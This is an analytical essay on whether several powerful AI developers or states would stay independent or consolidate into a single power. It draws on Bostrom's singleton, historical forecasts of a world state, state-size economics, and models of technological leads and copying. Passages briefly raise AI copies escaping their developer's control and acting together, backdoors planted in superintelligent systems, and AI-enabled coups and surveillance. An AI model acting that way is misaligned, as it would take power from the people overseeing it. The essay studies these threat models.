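# Would a World of Many Powerful AI Systems Last, or End Under One Power?

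## What a singleton, a multipolar world and stability mean

Scholars of international relations have long studied whether power stays divided among several independent actors or ends up with one. By the late 1990s, researchers studying the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) had taken up a version of this question about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A company, government or machine that reached superintelligence well before everyone else might use its lead to stop the others from ever catching up. If several reached it at about the same time, they might hold one another in check, for a while or for good.

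In a multipolar world, several powers hold one another in check, and none can control or eliminate all the others. The opposite outcome is a singleton, one power that no other can challenge.

### The singleton

The term "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

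A unipolar system can fall short of being a singleton. In the 1990s the United States was far stronger than any other state, and scholars commonly call the system of those years unipolar. But Russia and China kept their own governments and nuclear weapons, and the United States could not tax them or redraw their borders.

Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats from inside as well as outside. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state that wins a race to superintelligence and then forcibly shuts down every other AI programme, which would deal with the outside threats. But the paper also warns that such a state may not be able to control threats from within. An engineer might plant a backdoor in the system, or one person might come to command millions of superintelligent AIs and use them for a coup. A state that collapsed this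 way would not have met Bostrom's definition, because it could prevent only the outside threats.

A singleton need not be a government. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons, but also a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that the people living under it hardly noticed it.

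A singleton can contain many independent minds. Bostrom already allowed for this in a 1998 mailing-list message, written while he was still looking for a good definition. In the later note he compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue conflicting aims under one legal order. He also allows a singleton with no central body. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

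In all these cases, according to Bostrom, the singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every side would prefer to avoid. This makes the concept useful but very broad. Two AI powers that signed a treaty neither could break might count as a singleton, though both would still exist and neither would have conquered the other. Conquest is therefore only one of many outcomes covered by the prediction that "a singleton will form". Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, partly because political units have grown larger over history.

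A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful scramble for space and the slow evolution of society toward something nobody wants. But he also argues that if a singleton goes bad, everything does. A badly run state today loses people to emigration and ground to its competitors, and it can copy better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no competitors to push it to improve and no neighbours to copy.

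The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively favor a world with many powerful AI systems. In their draft on what they call the polarity problem, they suppose that one superintelligence in ten is aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity has a 10% chance that it is aligned. If there are many, about 10% will be aligned, and humanity will have allies. They concede that endless fighting among the AIs could leave humans as casualties. The comparison also assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If every developer used the same training methods, a flaw in those methods could affect the whole population, and having many AIs would protect humanity much less.

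### Which actors count as powers, and how many there are

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligent AI systems. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, by the independent researcher Misaki Inoue (2026), describes a multipolar scenario in which the competing powers are states or corporations that each hold a share of the technology. The choice of what to count can change the number of powers. If one government controls five AI companies, counting companies gives five powers, but counting governments gives one. If a company runs ten million copies of one AI model and can switch them all off, the copies are agents and the company is the power. If the copies escaped the company's control and acted together, the AI system would be the power.

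An actor counts as a power if no other actor could control or eliminate it. States meet this standard against most rivals, and companies meet it against each other. But a company's home government can usually regulate it, break it up or seize it, so companies are powers only as far as governments allow.

The number of powers matters as much as their type. A world with a handful of AI powers resembles an oligopoly, a market with few sellers. Each power knows its rivals, watches them, and can join with some against others, so game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is the natural tool for studying such a world. In a world with billions of AI agents of roughly similar strength, no agent can track all the rest, and the outcome depends on overall forces such as prices, competition and the rate at which different kinds of agent multiply. Economists and evolutionary biologists have better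 models for that than strategists do. A real world could also fall between these extremes, with a few large powers above a great mass of small agents.

Inoue makes a related distinction between the multipolar scenario and an "ecosystem" scenario from the Japanese AI-alignment community, in which AI agents, people and companies depend on one another in a dense network. Inoue expects the ecosystem to be robust because an AI with goals of its own would not want to wreck a network it needed. But the scenario assumes mutual dependence by definition. An AI that could do without the others would lose this reason for restraint, and Inoue's paper, a conceptual exercise built on Aristotle's classification of governments, offers no evidence on whether any AI could.

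The number of powers also affects how a singleton could form. If there are three, one war or merger can leave only two. If there are a billion agents, no single event changes much, so a singleton would have to come from gradual concentration, a new actor rising above the rest, or the spread of shared goals.

### Two senses of stability

Calling a multipolar world stable can mean that its powers will avoid a major war, or that there will continue to be several of them. Much of the older debate conflates these two meanings.

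The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer define stability as a probability in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). According to reading notes from 2008 that quote the article, it is the probability that the system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war breaks out. For an individual nation, stability means that it will probably survive as an independent state, with its territory intact and without much risk of a war for its survival.

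Deutsch and Singer define stability in terms of probability. They contrast this with the approach of Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematics of arms races, who considered a system stable if it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. The probabilistic definition is useful because a system might recover from every ordinary shock and still, once in a few centuries, meet one too large for it, and only a probability can express how often that happens.

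A system can meet one part of the definition and fail another. Europe could fight a terrible war and still emerge with several great powers, none of them dominant. A singleton could keep the peace by force, but it would be dominant. Kenneth Waltz, another leading theorist of international relations, treated durability and peace separately in a 1993 article. According to a blog's notes on that article (2021), he thought a multipolar system was very durable, since almost any event leaves several powers standing, but prone to war. He thought a bipolar system, with two leading powers, was less durable but more peaceful. Deutsch and Singer, by contrast, had expected more powers to bring less war. They were also more pessimistic than Waltz about survival. In their model, even multipolar systems that follow the rules of the balance of power destroy themselves in the long run, though tight bipolar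 systems are even less stable.

The question here is whether several independent powers will continue to exist. War matters only as one way a single power might become dominant. Two powers are enough, so a bipolar world counts as multipolar. A multipolar world can also last even if some of its powers do not. Deutsch and Singer cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's figures for Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527, a compounded loss of about 0.9% a year. Most of the cities lost their independence, but Italy was still multipolar.

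### Two rates

If we treat stability as a probability, we can calculate how long a multipolar world is likely to last. Let *c* be the rate of consolidation, the chance in any one year that a multipolar world becomes a singleton. Suppose that *c* is 1% and that a singleton, once formed, never breaks up. The chance that a multipolar world is still multipolar after *n* years is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 50% after 69 years, 37% after a century and 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years.

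So any constant rate above zero, however small, produces a singleton in the end. But the rate might fall, perhaps because the powers get better at defending themselves, and if it falls fast enough, a singleton is not inevitable. Suppose that it starts at 1% and falls by 3% of its value each year, to 0.97%, 0.941% and so on. The yearly chances then add up to only 0.01/0.03, or one third, over all of future time. The probability of never consolidating is close to e^(−1/3) (where e is about 2.718), or about 72%. Nearly all of the risk falls in the first century.

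A falling rate isn't always enough, though. The table compares four illustrative cases, all of which start at 1%.

| Yearly chance of consolidation | Still multipolar after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Falls by 3% of its value each year | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 ... | 50% | 9% | 0 |

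In the last row, the yearly chance of a singleton keeps falling, but the multipolar world is still certain to end because the yearly chances add up without limit. As long as no single year makes a singleton certain, a multipolar world has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum of the yearly chances is finite.

The risk could also be concentrated in a few years. In many arguments about AI, a leader might break away during a short period of very rapid progress, which is followed by calm. If the risk were 5% a year for ten years and zero afterward, the world would have about a 60% chance of staying multipolar. Events in those ten years would then matter far more than any long-run tendency.

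Nobody knows how likely a multipolar world is to end in a given year, and this uncertainty raises the estimated chance that it lasts a century. If the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting a century rises from 37% to about 53%, because a world with the low rate would probably survive, which pulls the average up. If a multipolar world did last the century, that would be evidence for the low rate, moving the odds in its favour from even to about six to one.

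So far a singleton has been permanent. Bostrom thinks it might be, if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew, but empires have broken up before. Let *e* now stand for the rate of break-up, the yearly chance that a singleton splits into several independent powers. Over a long enough time the world moves back and forth, and the share of time it spends multipolar, *m*, settles where the flows in the two directions are equal:

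*m* × *c* = (1 − *m*) × *e*, which gives *m* = *e* / (*c* + *e*).

If a multipolar world has a 1% chance each year of consolidating into a singleton, and a singleton has a 0.1% chance each year of breaking up, a multipolar period lasts a hundred years on average and a singleton a thousand. The world is then multipolar about 9% of the time. If both rates were ten times higher, the average periods would shrink to ten years and a hundred, but the share would stay at 9% because it depends only on the ratio of the rates. If the rates were equal, the world would be multipolar half the time.

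The long-run share is a poor guide to the next few generations. If a multipolar world becomes a singleton at a rate of 1% a year and a singleton breaks up at a rate of 0.1% a year, a world that starts out multipolar has a 39% chance of being multipolar a century later, close to the 37% chance if singletons never broke up. Both rates might also fall toward zero together. The formula would then no longer apply, and whichever arrangement was in place when they fell would stay. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time once reached.

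The percentages above are invented for illustration. Real rates would change with technology and politics, and the chance of a singleton in one year would depend on how close the leader already was. The calculation is still useful for sorting arguments by which rate they affect. A technological lead that compounds raises *c*, and a coalition against the leader lowers it. Good surveillance by a singleton lowers *e*.

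In October 2026 the world is multipolar whether one counts companies or states. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable systems in existence, and the lead has changed hands among them. Chinese developers are not far behind. AI systems mostly run on hardware that companies or governments own, and none yet counts as a power in its own right. The two leading states are the United States and China, and each has nuclear weapons and authority over the developers on its own soil. If a government took over its country's AI companies, far fewer companies would count as powers, but there would still be two leading states.

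## The growth of political units and the singleton hypothesis

Humans lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and in the last century states have added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it will end in a singleton. This is partly why Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not.

Bostrom also thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while widespread cryptography could make a centralised one harder to create. A catastrophe might bring about a singleton sooner. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could build support for a stronger international body.

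Whether the trend will continue depends on why political units grew in the first place.

### Conquest and cooperation

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro writes in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that people lived in self-governing bands or villages for some two million years. Villages began to combine around 5000 BC, the first state formed about a thousand years later, and the process kept speeding up. Carneiro rejected the idea that villages merged by agreement. In a passage quoted in *Sociocultural Systems*, he argues that independent political units have proved unable to give up sovereignty unless outside conditions force them. He thought growing populations fought over land. Losers who could move away kept their independence, but those whose escape was blocked by mountains, deserts or other villages had to submit. Repeated conquest then turned villages into chiefdoms and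 chiefdoms into states.

*The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy*, which draws on archaeological evidence from Mexico, proposes that political hierarchies formed because of competition between communities rather than population pressure. This matters for forecasting because world population growth is slowing, but competition can continue as long as there are rivals.

Carneiro later described the process as competitive exclusion, a principle from ecology. If two species live on the same resources in the same place, the one with even a small advantage eventually displaces the other. He thought that polities (independent political units of any size) compete in a similar way, so their number should keep falling until one is left.

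The journalist Robert Wright gives cooperation a larger role in *Nonzero* (1999), which Bostrom cites for the trend. Many dealings between people are non-zero-sum, meaning both sides can gain, as when two villages trade or share the cost of an irrigation canal. Better communication and transport let people cooperate over longer distances, and larger organisations form to collect the gains.

Either process could stop short of a singleton. Conquest produces a single ruler only if the conqueror's empire holds together long enough to absorb everyone else. Cooperation may not need a single ruler, since two states can trade under a treaty and remain separate.

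### Predicting the date of a world state

In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical atlases to measure the areas of empires and listed the three largest at regular intervals since 3000 BC. No empire exceeded about 1.4 million square kilometres before roughly 650 BC. Persia then reached 5.5 million, the Mongols 24 million and the British about 35 million.

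Taagepera attributes the jump around 600 BC to better delegation. Earlier rulers had no reliable way to lend power to a governor and take it back, so governors more than about a week's travel from the capital tended to become independent princes. Persia had appointed provincial governors and relay stations that sped up messages. The telegraph later cut communication times from months to hours.

To track the whole world, Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of polities, which gives more weight to large ones. If *A* is the total land area and *A*ᵢ is the area of each polity, the effective number is

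*N* = *A*² / Σ*A*ᵢ².

Four polities with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of 3, the same as three equal polities. Taagepera estimates that the world's effective number by area fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. He also calculated it by population and found that it fell from about a thousand to 15.

He fitted an exponential curve to each series. The number by area halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The number by population halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300. A combined version reaches one around 4000.

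Taagepera reports similar predictions by others. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50%, Marano projected that the largest empire would fill all dry land by 3500, and Carneiro expected the number of political units to reach one around 2300. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extrapolates the share of the world held by the top state. A companion chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), returns to the effective number of states.

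| Forecast | What it extrapolates | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Past empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of polities | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share held by the top state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |
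| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |

The dates differ by more than 3,000 years. Naroll assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the largest state today, Russia, is almost a quarter smaller. Carneiro estimated that there were 600,000 political units in 1000 BC, and there are about 200 today. At the same average percentage rate of decline, the number would reach one around the year 4000, so Carneiro's date requires the decline to speed up greatly.

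*Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) used 289 archaeological cases instead of historical atlases and also found that political integration has increased over time.

But the trend is weaker than the curves suggest. Taagepera found no lasting decline in the effective number by population since about AD 100, when it was already down to about 5. Much of the growth in area came from states claiming thinly populated land, such as the Mongol steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have already claimed nearly all such land outside Antarctica, so a state could now set a new size record only by taking territory from other states or merging with them. The data also have gaps, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that it is easy to overlook an empire the size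 of Pakistan that lasted a century or two.

Large polities have not become more durable either. Taagepera found that 78 of them stayed above half their peak size for a median of 130 years, with no trend over five millennia. If the risk of break-up were constant, that median would imply a chance of about 0.5% a year. A singleton might last longer because it would have no outside enemies, but past empires give little evidence on this because they all had neighbours.

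### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt cites Carneiro's figures as evidence, but his main argument is about what drives states to unite. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state would require countries to stop seeing one another as physical threats, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and to accept binding decisions from a common authority. They could still keep their own armies, cultures and economies.

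Wendt starts with arms races. Countries with no authority above them cannot fully trust one another, so they compete to develop better weapons, and war becomes more destructive. This gives them a reason to unite for protection, but Wendt does not think this is enough to make them do so. Nuclear powers can deter one another and stay independent, as they did in the Cold War. Even countries that would all be safer under a common authority may not trust one another enough to create it.

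He therefore adds a second motive, the desire to be recognized by others as having rights and standing. An empire that denies recognition to the people it conquers will eventually face revolt and break up. If neither side can conquer the other, both eventually have reason to recognize each other and avoid the losses of fighting.

Wendt describes five stages in which states begin as enemies, accept one another's sovereignty, settle disputes without war, defend one another against attack, and finally form a world state. He argues that every stage before the last is unstable. Even if all countries had promised to defend one another, for example, one could leave, rearm and attack. The great powers have the most to lose by giving up sovereignty, but Wendt expects them to give it up once destructive weapons have spread so widely that staying out is more dangerous than joining. He guesses that a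 world state will take 100 to 200 years to form, though his argument does not depend on the date.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. He argues that Wendt neglects human agency while relying on it, and that calling a world state inevitable distracts from what would make one possible. *Emergence of World Statehood*, a later critique, finds the account of recognition instructive but says its epistemological and ontological status is unclear.

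Wendt's claim is also hard to test. He allows for temporary reversals, so a century of fragmentation would not refute it. His argument that empires fail depends partly on how hard it is to suppress people who want recognition. If AI systems did the policing, suppression could become easier, and a world empire might last without granting recognition to anyone.

### The rise in the number of states since 1945

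The UN had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the newcomers, such as Sweden and Japan, already existed in 1945, but most became independent when the colonial empires, and later the Soviet Union, broke up.

Taagepera's effective number is a better test of the trend than UN membership because tiny states hardly affect it. By area, it rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was near its peak, to 24 in 1995. His fitted curve gives about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. Measured by area, then, decolonisation brought the world back toward the long-term trend after a period of unusual concentration. By population, however, the effective number in 1995 was 15, well above the curve's value of about 6.

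The historical values by area differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten in either direction. For 1995, that allows any effective number from about 3 to about 290. A few decades of fragmentation therefore cannot refute the long-term trend, but the trend is also a very weak basis for predicting the next century.

### The best size for a state

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore developed a model that can explain why states sometimes grow and sometimes split. A larger state can spread the fixed costs of government over more people, but its people disagree more about what the government should do.

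In a simple version, people are evenly spaced along a line, and those who live further apart want more different policies. A state with *s* people pays a fixed cost *k* for its government, courts and army, so each person pays *k*/*s*. The government sits in the middle, and each person loses an amount *a* for every place that separates them from it. The average distance is *s*/4, so the average cost per person is

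*C* = *k*/*s* + *as*/4.

As the state grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when the tax saved by adding one more person equals the extra cost of disagreement, so *k*/*s*² = *a*/4. The best size is therefore

*s*\* = 2√(*k*/*a*).

If *k* is 400 and *a* is 1, the best size is 40, at a cost of 20 per person. A state half or twice that size would cost 25 per person. The best size would double if the fixed cost quadrupled or the cost of disagreement fell to a quarter.

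People near the border are twice as far from the government as the average person, so they prefer a smaller state. Their cost is *k*/*s* + *as*/2, which is lowest at a size about 30% below *s*\*. If border regions can leave freely, states may therefore end up smaller than is best overall.

This helps to explain the period since 1945. Colonial rulers could largely ignore what their subjects wanted, but this became harder as independence movements grew. Freer trade let small countries sell to the world, so they no longer needed a large home market. Alliances lowered *k* by letting them share the cost of defence.

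The model also gives an estimate of how much would have to change before a single state became the best arrangement. Let *W* be the world's population. One state would cost each person *k*/*W* + *aW*/4, while two equal states would cost 2*k*/*W* + *aW*/8. A single state costs less only if *k*/*a* is greater than *W*²/8. If the best number today were 15 equal states, matching Taagepera's figure by population, *k*/*a* would have to rise more than a hundredfold.

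AI could raise or lower *k*. If every state needed its own very expensive AI systems to stay secure, *k* would rise and favour larger states. If AI did the work of officials, judges and soldiers cheaply, *k* would fall and small states would become easier to run.

The effect on *a* could be larger. A government that used AI to tailor its policies to each town could reduce the harm from disagreement, and people might then accept a larger state. AI could also let a ruler ignore disagreement by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. People would still live under policies they disliked, but their disagreement would no longer limit the size of the state. A ruler might not need to trust distant governors either, if loyal AI systems could do their jobs.

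The model leaves out conquest. A small state may be the cheapest to run and still lose its independence to a stronger neighbour.

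## Whether a technological lead grows or shrinks

Many forecasts of a singleton begin with a developer who reaches some powerful technology slightly before everyone else. A lead of a few months could grow until no rival can compete, or it could vanish. The outcome depends on whether progress speeds up as the technology improves and on how quickly rivals can copy it.

### Two developers on the same curve

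Suppose that two AI developers improve in exactly the same way, but one of them started later. If *C*(*t*) is the leader's capability at time *t* and *L* is the lag, the follower's capability is *C*(*t* − *L*). The leader is ahead by the ratio

*r* = *C*(*t*) / *C*(*t* − *L*).

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower stays *L* months behind, the ratio *r* of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at 2^(*L*/*d*) however long the race goes on. With a lag of four months, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

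If the percentage growth rate rises, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's also rises, even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(24 − *t*), with *t* in months. It would reach infinity in month 24, which is impossible, but a real process could follow the curve for a while. If the percentage growth rate falls, for example because capability rises only with the square of time, the ratio shrinks toward one.

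| Path of capability | Ratio in month 12 | Month 20 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square of time | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Doubles every four months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows the hyperbola | 1.33 | 2 | 5 |

The follower is four months behind in every cell of the table.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classify these paths by an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better. They hold the number of human researchers and computing power (compute) fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, technology rises with the square of time; with 1, it doubles steadily; and with 2, it follows the hyperbola. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research effort.

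Even with an elasticity above 1, the leader needs time to benefit from it. Suppose each round of AI-led research doubles capability. If a round takes three months because the developer has to train a new model, a four-month lead leaves time for only one full round before the follower starts. If the AI could improve its own software in two weeks without retraining, the leader would complete eight rounds and become 256 times as capable as when it started. *Recursive self-improvement*, the usual name for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, therefore covers both slow loops that rivals can keep up with and loops too fast for them to match. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay in each round, along with the research gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of each further improvement.

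A ceiling on AI capability would also limit the lead. If capability levels off, a follower four months behind on the same curve reaches the same level four months after the leader. The leader would have only those four months to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as ownership of most of the world's chips. Building factories and power plants takes longer than that today.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

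Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress is speeding itself up now. In their model, it does so if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research institute Epoch AI's overall measure of how capable a model is. The third term is then about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one ECI point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

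Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that each one-point increase in a model's score actually makes engineers about 9% faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude, which comes to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

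This is weak evidence against a runaway, because the 9% is an average over a period when the benefit of each point was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the benefit would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The estimate of the return to research could also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return is below 1, and a runaway would require a benefit of more than 15% a point.

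An acceleration could also be short, because AI speeds up some parts of model development more than others. If training a model takes two steps that use equal resources and AI improves only one of them, AI can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A leader in a growth spurt would pull ahead and then stall, and the follower would have its own spurt later and catch up. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that new algorithms help most when developers have much more compute to run them on, so a leader whose compute stopped growing might stop improving.

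In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more confident about rapid AI progress, giving a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

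### A follower that copies

So far the follower has repeated the leader's work at the same pace. In practice it can copy, which is usually faster than discovering. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, *g* the leader's yearly progress in log points (0.2 log points is about 22%), and *s* the share of the log gap that the follower closes each year. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *g* − *sx*,

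and the gap stops changing when *x* = *g*/*s*. If the leader gains 0.2 log points a year and the follower closes 40% of the gap, *x* settles at 0.5, and the ratio at e^0.5, or about 1.65.

The size of the initial lead hardly matters in the long run. A leader that starts ten times ahead is about 2.1 times ahead after five years, and one that starts level with the follower is about 1.5 times ahead. These figures assume the follower does no research of its own. If it also gained 0.1 log points a year by itself, the ratio of leader to follower would settle at about 1.28.

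Once the gap settles, the follower's lag in time is *x*/*g*, which equals 1/*s*, or two and a half years in this example, whatever the leader's speed. If the leader progressed five times as fast and the follower closed the same share of the gap each year, the lag would still be two and a half years, but the ratio would be about 12. If the leader kept speeding up, the ratio would never settle unless the follower closed a larger and larger share of the gap each year.

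### How technology leaks, and what stops it

Researchers publish results and take what they know with them when they change jobs. Rivals can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho also cites AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having little public information about it.

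Ho doubts that this kind of copying is enough for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. Even a company that knew the recipe on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. The leaders also copy from the followers and attract staff by paying more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

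*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers more. Ho estimates very tentatively that it could cut the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Four billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. But small copies lose much of the original model's ability. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while distilled versions answered 62.1% with 32 billion active parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

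Rivals can also catch up by using spies or hackers to steal secrets, or by buying a robot or a chip and taking it apart.

A leader can close some of these channels. It can stop publishing and keep its best models for itself or a few chosen customers, which makes distillation harder. But customers' payments help fund its compute, so restricting sales can slow its own progress. Suppose that secrecy halved the share of the gap that followers close each year, from 40% to 20%, and cut the leader's own annual progress from 0.2 to 0.15 log points. The leader would then settle at about 2.1 times the followers' level instead of 1.65 times. Secrecy widens the lead as long as it slows followers' copying by a larger proportion than it slows the leader.

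People might stop leaking secrets altogether if AI systems did the research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argues that no human would then know the important secrets, that human spies couldn't join a company staffed by AIs, and that stopping AIs from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. The last claim depends on the AIs being loyal to their developer. A rival could still take apart products the AIs designed, though a fast leader might have replaced those products by the time the rival finished.

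### How far behind followers are now

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model. The makers of these models usually have less compute than the leaders, so their lag is a test of how well copying works. In Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, open-weight models were three months behind the best models on average, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By May 2026 the lag was four months, or 8 points.

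The lag in months has changed little, but the frontier has been moving quickly. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points per log point of compute, an 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than 30-fold a year, or about 3.1-fold in four months. If it grew 900-fold a year instead, a four-month lag would mean a roughly tenfold gap in effective compute.

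The individual scores are uncertain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs, and six to seven months on hacking and other cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in earlier tests. It based this on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which performed about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker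 than the strongest closed American models.

The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Ho expects this gap to last for two or three years because export controls limit China's access to chips. He is less sure about what happens after that, partly because leading companies can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if their compute advantage stayed the same.

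The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. Their ECI scores were 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A developer that kept a much stronger model for internal research would have a longer lead than the figures show, and a lead would be most likely to grow in this case.

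### How long rivals took to copy weapons

Secrecy delayed other countries from building atomic bombs but didn't stop them. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies shortened the delay. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb closely followed its design. In 1946 Congress restricted nuclear information so tightly that even Britain, a wartime partner, had to finish its bomb without American help. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

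Other weapons have taken less time or much more to match. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. Modern weapons may be harder to copy because building an engine or a radar-absorbing surface takes experience that can't be learned from drawings. Two cases are too few to establish that, and the lag also depends on how much a country wants the weapon and when it starts.

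The Soviet Union's four-year lag in building an atomic bomb did not leave it powerless, because a bomb as good as the American design of 1945 could still destroy a city. If AI capability doubled every four months, a four-year lead would be twelve doublings, making the leader about 4,000 times as capable. Whether the weaker side could still deter an attack would depend on the weapons and defences involved.

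### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the mathematics of accelerating growth to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, through economic growth alone.

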